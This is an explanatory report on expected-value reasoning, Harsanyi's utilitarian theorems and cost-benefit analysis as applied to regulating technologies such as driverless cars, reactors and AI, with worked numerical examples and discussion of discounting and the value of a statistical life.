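# Rational utilitarianism and expected-value decisions about new technologies

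## Expected value and utilitarianism in decisions about new technology

A regulator can permit, restrict or delay a new technology, and usually has to choose before anyone knows what the technology will do. Rational utilitarianism is one account of how to make that choice. On this account, the better outcome is the one with more total well-being, and a regulator who is uncertain about outcomes should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest sum. Economists and philosophers have applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear power, genetically modified crops, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence.

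The California Department of Motor Vehicles made such a choice on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department barred Waymo from every freeway in the state until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The cars still run on city streets. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, so the department was acting to prevent possible future harm.

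### Expected value

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a driverless service would prevent 100 road deaths in its first year if its software is sound, and would cause 300 if the software has a hidden fault. Engineers put the chance of a fault at 10 percent. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Counted in lives saved, permitting the service has an expected value of

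0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

Confining the cars to city streets would save 50 lives if the software is sound and lose 50 if it is faulty, for an expected 40 lives saved. Delaying the service for a year has an expected value of zero. The regulator should therefore permit the service, though the ranking depends heavily on the engineers' estimate of the chance of a fault. If that chance is above one in six, restriction is better than permission, and if it is above one in two, delay is better than either.

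An expected value is an average, and it may not match any possible outcome. Permission has an expected value of 60 lives saved, but it will either save 100 people or kill 300. *Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, illustrates this with two charities. One is certain to save a single life. The other has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000, because a cheap drug will work either on everyone or on no one. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation, but there is a 99 percent chance that it will save no one.

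The traditional defence of using expected value for a one-off choice is that people who follow averages do well in the long run. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian think this is not enough, because failures can be correlated. If the drug does not work, it will fail however often donors pay for it. They argue instead from coin tosses. Most people would choose a coin toss that saves five lives on heads over saving one life for certain, and a toss that saves fifteen over saving five for certain. If the tosses are made in sequence, anyone with both preferences accepts a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen lives over saving one for certain. Adding more tosses in the same way leads to the 1 percent gamble. The argument is good, but it needs the premise that a bet worth taking after the first coin has landed heads is also worth committing to beforehand. Theorists who reject expected value for long shots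 tend to reject something close to that premise.

### The physician and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the standard example of why the best choice need not be the one most likely to turn out best. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), a physician, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the condition but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

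The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns values to the outcomes: 100 for a perfect cure, 90 for partial relief and −100 for death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug A has an expected value of 90, so Jill should prescribe it, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

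The result does not depend on the even odds. If Jill had evidence for B, she would need to be more than 95 percent sure of it before B had a higher expected value than A. At 94 percent, B would very probably be the best drug, but prescribing it would still be a mistake. These numbers also understate the case against B, since they make death only as bad as clear skin is good. If death were set at −10,000, she would need to be about 99.9 percent sure.

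In one sense, Jill ought to have prescribed whichever drug was in fact the cure. But she could not have followed that advice, and nobody would praise her for picking B and getting lucky. Similarly, a regulator can be right on the evidence to permit a technology that ends in disaster, or reckless to approve one that turns out well.

Jill can calculate expected value in her head, but a regulator often cannot, so it matters whether expected value is a standard for which option is right or a procedure for reaching a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this distinction to R. Eugene Bales, who drew it in 1971. A rule such as "Keep the cars off freeways until the maker has fixed the fault" contains no probabilities, yet a department that follows such rules may do better by the standard of expected value than one that attempts a new calculation every time.

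Some utilitarians adopted expected utility because nobody can know which act will actually have the best results. The philosopher Feldman argues that their theory is still impractical. He has a point, at least about procedures, since a full calculation needs a list of the options, the possible outcomes of each, and a probability and a value for every outcome. Rules of thumb help, but someone has to find out which ones work. Experience can show this for familiar, short-run effects, but it is a much poorer guide to effects that arrive decades later.

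### Utility and aversion to risk

Lives and dollars are easy to count, but each additional one may not matter equally to the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli, in which a lottery ticket has a 50 percent chance of paying 20,000 ducats and a 50 percent chance of paying nothing. Buying the ticket for 9,000 ducats makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, even though the expected payment is 10,000 ducats for both. Bernoulli's explanation was that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the richer people are, the less another ducat is worth to them.

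Utility is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth, and expected utility is the probability-weighted sum of utilities instead of ducats. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose a walker thinks rain is 60 percent likely and rates being dry without an umbrella at 10, dry with one at 5 and wet at 0. She should carry the umbrella, because carrying it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If she rates the same outcomes at 8, 4 and 2, she should leave it at home, because leaving it now has an expected utility of 4.4 and carrying it has 4, even though she ranks the outcomes in the same order.

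Economists usually describe diminishing marginal utility with a one-parameter family of functions:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\ \text{ for } \eta\neq 1,\qquad u(c)=\ln c\ \text{ for } \eta=1.$$

Here *c* is money or consumption and η is the curvature parameter, which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion. As *Why wait?* (2026) defines it, η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when resources grow by 1 percent. At η = 0 the function is a straight line and the chooser cares only about the average. At η = 2, doubling a person's income cuts the worth of an extra dollar to a quarter. (The letter varies: *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), which applies the same function to the scores used in training AI systems, has γ.)

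Greater curvature in the utility function lowers a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that has the same utility. A coin toss between an income of $50,000 and one of $150,000 has an average of $100,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under the threat of human extinction from AI, uses curvatures of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range that covers the reasonable empirical estimates. At those values, the toss is worth about $90,600, $86,600, $80,400 and $75,000.

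The differences look modest at this scale but become much larger when a technology could make people enormously richer. When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit however rich people become, so even a very large acceleration of growth can justify only a limited risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* cautions that this calculation assumes η describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction as well as how individuals spread consumption over time, though it is not obvious why it should.

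The curvature of a utility function is also a questionable account of caution itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected-utility theory has to give both the same curved utility function, although only one of them values the second cup less than the first.

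The economist Matthew Rabin identified a further difficulty in 2000. If a person who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Plenty of sensible people would refuse the small bet but take the large one if the prize were high enough, so their caution cannot all come from the falling value of each extra dollar. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, therefore adds a separate function for how much weight a person gives to the worse outcomes.

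### Known risk and deep uncertainty

All these calculations require probabilities. A roulette player can calculate them, and an insurer can estimate them from long records of similar accidents. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence is not enough to determine precise probabilities, or even to list all the possible outcomes.

People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, as Daniel Ellsberg illustrated in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that the probability of black is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third. Researchers still disagree about whether preferring known odds is a mistake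 or a reasonable response to thin evidence.

Analysts can represent thin evidence with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose the engineers in the driverless-car example can say only that the chance of a fault is between 5 and 30 percent. Across that range, the expected value of permission falls from 80 to −20, and that of restriction falls from 45 to 20. Several decision rules can be applied to these ranges, and they lead to different choices.

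| Option | Lives saved if sound | Lives saved if faulty | Expected value at 10% | Lowest expected value, 5–30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −300 | 60 | −20 | 300 |
| Restrict | 50 | −50 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Expected value favours permission at the engineers' original figure of 10 percent. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, favours delay. Restriction has the highest minimum expected value across the range. It also has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best option's result in the same circumstances.

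*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of the models that economists use for climate policy, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative. In the table's example, maximin would select delay even if the chance of a fault were one in a million, because the rule ignores both the probabilities and the lives that the service might save. Climate modellers most often rerun the calculation with different assumptions to check whether the answer changes, as it does in the driverless-car case.

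A missing outcome is harder to deal with than a missing probability, because rerunning an expected-value calculation with different probabilities will not add an outcome that nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. One response is to adopt precautionary principles, which call for protection before the cause or likelihood of a harm is established.

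### Where utilitarianism comes in

So far, this report has treated the value of an outcome as a number without explaining what determines it. According to total utilitarianism, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, which one might at least be able to add up across people. Contemporary decision theorists usually use it to mean a measure of one person's preferences, and it is far from clear how to add one person's preferences to another's.

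Utilitarianism ranks outcomes, whereas expected-utility theory ranks gambles using numbers assigned to their outcomes, and those numbers can represent anything. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian imagine a man whose aim in life is to eat as many corn fritters as possible, and who can consistently maximise the expected number he eats. Even a moralist who forbids killing the innocent to save others can use the theory. If the value of saving lives approaches a limit of 100 as the number saved grows, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of rescues will justify a killing that is certain to happen.

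A utilitarian about outcomes does not have to be neutral about risk either. Suppose the thousand people in the charity example are the only people in existence, and utility is the square root of the number who survive. Saving one person for certain then has a utility of 1, while the 1 percent chance of saving everybody has an expected utility of about 0.32. Someone with this utility function agrees with every total utilitarian about which outcomes are better, but still chooses the certain rescue. In a population of eight billion, the same function is almost linear over a thousand lives, so the gamble again has the higher expected utility. Aversion to risk in total well-being therefore makes little difference to most decisions about technology, but it may matter a great deal for those that put a large share of humanity at stake.

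Rational utilitarianism accepts both theories and also assumes that the utility of an outcome is its total well-being. An extra dollar may add less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, so the relationship between money and well-being may be curved. Different people's well-being is then added together without any further curvature.

The word "rational" fits the work of the economist John Harsanyi, who derived a form of utilitarianism from expected-utility theory and a few moral premises. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) called the theory's postulates "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". "Rational utilitarianism" is a description rather than the name of an established school. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian use the term "expectational utilitarianism", and Feldman uses "expected utility utilitarianism". Harsanyi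 was a rule utilitarian, as the title of Molavi Vasséi's *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game* indicates. He judged individual acts by general rules, which he judged by their consequences.

Usage also differs on how decision theory is combined with utilitarianism. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes using it to state a moral principle, such as "maximise expected well-being", from using it to argue for one. A regulator can adopt the principle because it seems humane or gives usable answers, without believing that rationality requires it.

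## Harsanyi's argument that rational choice leads to utilitarianism

The classical utilitarians told people to add up well-being, but gave little reason for adding it rather than, say, giving extra weight to the worst off. Harsanyi offered a reason by arguing that anyone who ranks risky options consistently, and who accepts that what is better for everybody is better overall, has to rank those options by a sum of individual utilities. Critics now accept the mathematics but dispute the premises and what the utilities measure.

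### The axioms

Expected-utility theory ranks prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so permitting a driverless service is one prospect and banning it is another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
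- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A and otherwise C is better than the same chance of B and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

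Independence means that a possibility common to both options cannot affect the choice between them. Critics of the theory mostly object to this axiom, and Buchak's risk-weighted utility does not include it. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit.

A ranking that obeys the axioms yields a utility scale. Jill, the physician with the three drugs, can assign 1 to a complete cure and 0 to death. On the values used earlier, Drug A is exactly as good as a drug with a 95 percent chance of curing the patient and a 5 percent chance of killing him, so partial relief has a utility of 0.95. Jill can place other outcomes on the scale in the same way and then rank gambles by their expected utility. The end points are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. These utilities, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,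 measure how large one gain is relative to another for the same person, but not how it compares with anyone else's gain.

### Why a sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied the axioms both to each person's ranking of prospects and to the social ranking. He then linked the rankings with a Pareto condition. Its usual form today is the ex ante Pareto principle: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these premises it follows that the social ranking maximises the expected value of

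$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n,$$

where each *U* is one person's utility and each *a* is a positive weight. (Harsanyi's original condition covered only cases in which everyone is indifferent, which leaves room for zero or negative weights.)

Two coin tosses show where the addition comes from. Suppose a new drug could benefit Ann, Bob, both or neither. In one toss, heads means that both benefit and tails that neither does. In the other, heads means that only Ann benefits and tails that only Bob does. Each of them has the same even chance either way, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. Since the social ranking also obeys expected-utility theory, the average of *W*(both) and *W*(neither) must equal the average of *W*(Ann only) and *W*(Bob only). Setting *W*(neither) at zero gives

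*W*(both) = *W*(Ann only) + *W*(Bob only).

Each person's weight comes from gambles that affect only that person. If only Ann has anything at stake, the social ranking must match hers, so *W*(Ann only) must be a fixed multiple of her utility.

A further premise, impartiality, makes the weights equal. Under impartiality, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The pair (2, 0) represents an outcome in which Ann has a utility of 2 and Bob has 0, assuming that a unit means the same for both.

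| Step | Claim | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2) | Impartiality |
| 2 | An even chance of (2, 0) or (0, 2) is as good as (2, 0) for certain | Expected-utility theory for the social ranking |
| 3 | For Ann and for Bob, that even chance is as good as a utility of 1 for certain | Expected-utility theory for each person |
| 4 | The even chance is as good as (1, 1) for certain | Ex ante Pareto |
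| 5 | (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1) | Transitivity |

All three outcomes are equally good, and each has a total of 2. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second step, because a coin toss gives Bob a fair chance that he lacks under the certain outcome. Without impartiality, the argument yields only some weighted sum. If Ann's weight were 3 and Bob's were 1, then (2, 0) would score 6, (1, 1) would score 4 and (0, 2) would score 2.

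*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which prompted a series of other proofs. Harsanyi also relied on an assumption that he did not state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the weighted sum still follows without that assumption, though the weights may not be unique.

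### Objections to ex ante Pareto

An egalitarian has grounds to reject ex ante Pareto, even though it looks close to undeniable. Ann and Bob always end up equal in the first of the two coin tosses, while one of them always ends up ahead in the second. Someone who cares about equality of results will prefer the first toss, although neither person's prospects are better in it. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, trace this pair of gambles to Roger Myerson.

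Disagreement about the facts causes more trouble for decisions about technology. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns that Harsanyi's theorem tacitly assumes one agreed set of probabilities, and that it fails when people use their own. In an invented example, a town is considering a new kind of reactor. Ann gains 10 units of utility if it works and loses 12 if it fails. Bob, who would get the repair contracts, gains 10 if it fails and loses 12 if it works. Ann is 90 percent sure it will work and Bob is 90 percent sure it will fail, so each expects to gain 7.8 units. Both vote for the reactor, even though it will lower their total utility by 2 units whether it works or fails.

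Unanimity of this kind carries little weight. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* cites Mongin and d'Aspremont's argument that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their empirical beliefs deserve less deference. A regulator can restore the theorem by applying its own probabilities to everyone, but it can then no longer claim to be choosing what the people affected think better for themselves.

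*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the social ranking violates the Pareto condition only slightly, it still comes close to a weighted sum.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other main argument, which he first published in 1953, does without the Pareto principle. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a badly paid official. That is a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he has to choose as if he had the same chance of occupying every position in society. If there are *n* people, he gives each position a probability of 1/*n*, and expected-utility theory tells him to maximise

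$$\frac{1}{n}\left(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n\right).$$

Harsanyi's impartial observer ranks outcomes by their average utility. Suppose that permitting a form of automation would leave three people with utilities of 12, 9 and 3, and that banning it would leave them with 7, 7 and 4. The observer prefers permission because the average would be 8, compared with 6 under a ban.

The observer must adopt other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. Someone who hates fish, judging a fish-heavy menu for a student dormitory, should ask how much the students like fish. Harsanyi thought such comparisons between people were possible because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so an observer with another person's biology and life history would have that person's utility function. He admitted that no observation can confirm this assumption, but argued that people already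 make it when they treat others as conscious. This argument is only partly convincing, because knowing that a stranger enjoys dinner is much easier than knowing how much. Still, officials who ration vaccines or road repairs cannot avoid rough comparisons, and the theory requires only that they make them as well as they can.

### Harsanyi against maximin

John Rawls used a very similar thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in it. However, his choosers do not use probabilities. They follow maximin, which means they judge institutions by how well the worst-off person does.

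Harsanyi (1975) replied with an example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. A New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. Under maximin, she must choose by the worst possible outcome, which is a poor job if she stays and death if she goes. She would therefore have to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning she could never cross a street.

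Expected utility lets her weigh the better job against the risk of dying in a crash. If death is 100,000 times as bad as the better job is good, she should fly as long as the chance of a crash is below about one in 100,000. Maximin doesn't allow this weighing. Harsanyi objected that it violates continuity, because it makes her whole decision depend on an event to which she may assign almost no probability.

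The example refutes maximin as a general rule. But Rawls defended maximin for the special situation of people choosing a society's basic principles, so Harsanyi also needed a case about distribution. He imagined one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The dose would restore the first patient to health but give the second only a few more months. Under Rawls's principle, the dose goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thought that under both utilitarianism and common sense it should go to the other patient, who would benefit much more.

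Rawls also objected to assigning probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid it. If someone can freely choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if he loses, her choice implies a view on whether his chance of winning is above or below one half. A person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so. But one choice between two bets reveals very little, and people who prefer known odds in Ellsberg's urn experiment make choices that fit no single set of probabilities. Harsanyi would call them irrational, but whether they are is the point in dispute.

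The flight example also doesn't count against every cautious rule. Suppose the New Yorker knows only that the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million. If she picks the option with the highest minimum expected value across that range, she will still go to Chicago.

### Rules and single acts

Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian. He asked which rule would have the best results if all rule utilitarians followed it, whereas an act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given and chooses the act with the best results.

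Harsanyi's example is a ballot measure with 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents, where voting is a slight nuisance. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to turn out, since only then does her vote decide the result. Most will stay home and the measure will fail. Rule utilitarians compare everybody voting with nobody voting, so they all vote and the measure passes.

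Harsanyi put even more weight on expectations and incentives. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever doing so is slightly better on balance, so other people cannot plan around her promises. Similarly, if a regulator promises to approve any vehicle that passes a published test, but abandons the test whenever a new calculation slightly favors a different decision, manufacturers will stop designing for the test.

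The aggregation theorem ranks prospects, so it does not settle whether to evaluate acts or rules. Not all utilitarians think the choice matters much. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, R. M. Hare holds that a sensible act utilitarian would bring people up on firm general principles and keep to them in nearly all cases, because people who reason afresh each time are often ignorant or biased in their own favour.

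### What the utilities measure

The theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that Harsanyi had not shown that these are the same quantity. Weymark (1991) made the objection formally precise in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, so a utility of 2 corresponds to a well-being of 4, and a utility of 1 to a well-being of 1. The theorem still implies that the utilities (2, 0) and (1, 1) are equally good, but the corresponding levels of well-being are (4, 0) and (1, 1). The first outcome has twice the total well-being of the second but is no better. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

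Harsanyi partly answered this objection in his reply to Rawls, who had complained that these utilities merely record a taste for gambling. Harsanyi reasoned that if a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he must want the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as he minds losing $5. Likewise, someone who risks her life to get a university education must want it very badly. But people can make the same choices under risk for different reasons, as the two coffee drinkers do, so Harsanyi's inference works only if people have no attitude to risk apart from how much they want things.

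Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point but think the theorem remains important because it links attitudes toward risk with attitudes toward inequality. If an even chance of doubling or losing all of one's well-being is just as good for a person as refusing the bet, utility rises linearly with well-being, and utilitarianism follows. If refusing is better, prioritarianism follows. One therefore cannot consistently recommend caution to each individual while being indifferent to inequality between them.

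John Broome, who did much to make Harsanyi's work known to philosophers, finds it implausible at first sight that taking the double-or-nothing bet is as good as refusing it. But he doubts that people have any clear prior idea of how much better one life is than another, beyond which is better. If so, utilitarians can define amounts of well-being by what people should accept under risk. Greaves defends a similar view with the example of cube-shaped packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She argues that "well-being" was indeterminate in this way before the 1940s, and that Harsanyi gave it one legitimate precise meaning.

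This reply works only if no rival measure of well-being has a better claim. Health economists use versions of at least two rivals. In the time trade-off method, people judge how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that well-being adds up over a life. In the person trade-off method, they judge how many people one would have to help in one way to match helping someone in another, which assumes that well-being adds up across people. Since neither method is neutral, Greaves's position is defensible, but it makes Harsanyi's conclusion less informative, because a prioritarian can accept the sum and say that the units already reflect her concern for the worse off.

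### Whether rationality requires impartiality

A millionaire who supports capitalism because it benefits him violates none of the four axioms. To become an impartial observer, he has to disregard his knowledge that he is the millionaire. Moehler (2013), in *Contractarian ethics and Harsanyi's two justifications of utilitarianism*, argues that this "impersonality constraint" is far from weak, that it generally contradicts individual rational agency, and that both of Harsanyi's arguments fail without it.

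Harsanyi agreed that reason alone does not make anyone moral. In his 1977 essay, he says that rational argument can establish only conditional advice, namely that people should maximise average utility if they want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve. Moehler's objection therefore defeats any claim that selfish people are irrational, but a public regulator's position is different because the job usually requires impartiality between citizens.

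Harsanyi also added moral restrictions that do not follow from the axioms. He replaced people's actual preferences with the "true" preferences they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice. These restrictions are reasonable, but someone has to decide which preferences count.

Expected-utility theory may also matter less to the result than Harsanyi supposed. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) prove aggregation theorems that are compatible with rejecting the theory's axioms. An older theorem by Marcus Fleming uses no probabilities. It assumes that when a choice affects only two people, everyone else's situation is irrelevant to which outcome is better. With some technical conditions, this too leads to a sum, though it leaves Sen's question open.

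### Populations that change

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist in every prospect being compared. But many policies change who will exist. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber mention climate policy, which affects death rates, and public education, which affects birth rates. A technology that alters lifespans or family size also changes who will exist.

The sum and the average of people's utilities rank every option identically when the population is fixed, but they can conflict when its size changes. Suppose a technology would double a population of 8 billion but lower its average utility from 10 to 7. Total utility would rise from 80 billion to 112 billion. Harsanyi thought that the average gave "incomparably superior results" in such cases, so he was not a total utilitarian about population.

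Gustafsson and colleagues give a good counterexample to maximising expected average utility. There are two equally likely states of the world. Ann exists only in the first, where she has a utility of 1 whatever anyone decides. Bob exists in both. The first policy gives him 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, and the second policy gives him 9 and 1. The second policy is better for Bob, who gets an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1, and it makes no difference to Ann. Yet its expected average is 3, compared with 4 for the first policy, because the first policy gives Bob his high score in the state where Ann's utility of 1 does not lower the average. The second policy has the higher expected total utility, at 5.5 compared with 4.5.

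Gustafsson and colleagues use dominance principles of this kind to derive a rule that maximises an expected sum even when the population varies. *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2023) derives the same type of rule from the axiom that it is better to give higher utility to possible people who are more likely to exist. Both results allow a "critical level", the utility above which an additional life makes the outcome better, but the axioms do not determine what that level should be. In the example of the 16 billion, the two populations are equally good if the critical level is 4. The larger population is better if the level is lower and worse if it is higher.

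## How a technology decision becomes a calculation

Harsanyi's theorem ranks policies by total well-being. Agencies cannot measure well-being directly, so they estimate how much people would pay for one result instead of another. Cost-benefit analysis adds up those amounts, and a policy passes if its benefits exceed its costs.

American agencies have worked under some version of this test since 1981. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), President Reagan ordered them that year to ensure that the benefits of their most significant regulations would "outweigh" the costs. President Clinton replaced that order with one, still in effect, that requires benefits to "justify" costs.

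### The steps

Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, gives the example of a waxy, carcinogenic coating that keeps vegetables fresh for longer. An analyst deciding whether to allow it would go through roughly these steps:

1. List the options, including doing nothing, and the effects of each. The coating may give workers cancer, it costs labour and materials, and it reduces spoilage.
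2. Attach probabilities, such as the chance that a worker who handles the coating develops cancer.
3. Convert every effect to dollars.
4. Discount effects that come later.
5. Add up the results for each option.
6. Change the uncertain inputs and see whether the ranking changes.

Even the first step involves judgement. Wolff points out in *Making the World Safe for Utilitarianism* that any action has an indefinite number of alternatives and that nobody can trace all its consequences. If the analyst never thinks of giving the workers masks, the calculation cannot show that they are the best option.

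For the third step, economists use the compensating variation, the sum of money a person would have to pay or receive after a change to be exactly as well off as before. Shrader-Frechette imagines a university that would raise parking fees by $200 a year to build a garage. Susan has to look neat for an off-campus job and would pay another $100 beyond the increase, so she counts as +$100. Sally is living on savings and prefers the cheap, muddy car park, so she counts as −$200. If there are three people like Susan for every one like Sally, the gains exceed the losses and the calculation supports building the garage.

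### The value of a statistical life

Safety rules mainly save lives, which have no market price. Economists therefore ask what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce that risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and Wolff treats such figures as equations for making safety decisions, without implying that the money makes up for a death.

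Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates, adjusting for education, experience and other influences on pay. If one job carries an extra one-in-25,000 risk of death each year and pays $400 more a year, the implied value is $10 million. The method works only if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Surveys avoid that problem by asking people directly how much they would pay to reduce a risk, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

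The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of preventing one death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department calculated this figure by adjusting its 2012 value of $9.1 million for inflation and real income growth. At $14.2 million per death, a $50 million crash barrier would have to prevent at least four deaths for its benefits to exceed its cost.

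A utilitarian would usually also consider how many years of life each person stands to gain. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) describes work in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi estimates the value of one year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, using a 3 percent interest rate. At $700,000 a year and that interest rate, saving someone with 40 years left is worth about $16 million, and saving someone with 10 years left about $6 million. An agency that assigns the same value to every death prevented treats the two rescues as equal.

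### Discounting

A dollar today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a dollar in fifty years. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a harm of size *F* that happens *t* years from now has a present value of

$$PV=\frac{F}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Take a harm of $1 billion, about 70 deaths at the Transportation Department's value, that will happen in fifty years.

| Discount rate | Present value of the harm | Equivalent deaths today |
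|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $372 million | 26 |
| 3 percent | $228 million | 16 |
| 7 percent | $34 million | 2.4 |

A safeguard that costs $100 million today and is certain to prevent the harm is well worth buying at a discount rate of 2 percent, but not at 7 percent. Part of the gap closes if the value of a statistical life keeps rising with incomes. But if it grew by 1 percent a year, the harm would still have a present value of only $56 million at the higher rate.

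Utilitarians accept discounting money because people in fifty years will probably be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them, but most object to discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists separate these two reasons for discounting in the formula *r* = δ + η*g*, where *r* is the discount rate, δ is impatience, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption and η is the curvature parameter from the discussion of risk. With no impatience, 2 percent growth and η = 1, the discount rate is 2 percent. A 7 percent rate with the same growth and no impatience would require an η of 3.5, well above the usual estimates.

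The argument for a 7 percent discount rate is that a regulation may displace private investment that would have earned about that much. This is a good reason to use the rate for a rule that raises factories' costs over the next decade, but a weak one for using it on a harm fifty years away, unless someone actually invests the money saved by not preventing the harm and keeps it for the victims.

### Rich and poor

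Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Suppose an agency has to put a polluting plant in one of two equally large neighbourhoods, and the plant would do the same damage to people's health in either. Residents of the rich neighbourhood would pay $1,000 each to keep it away, while residents of the poor one could afford only $200. Cost-benefit analysis favours putting the plant in the poor neighbourhood, whereas a utilitarian would count the harm to health as equal in both.

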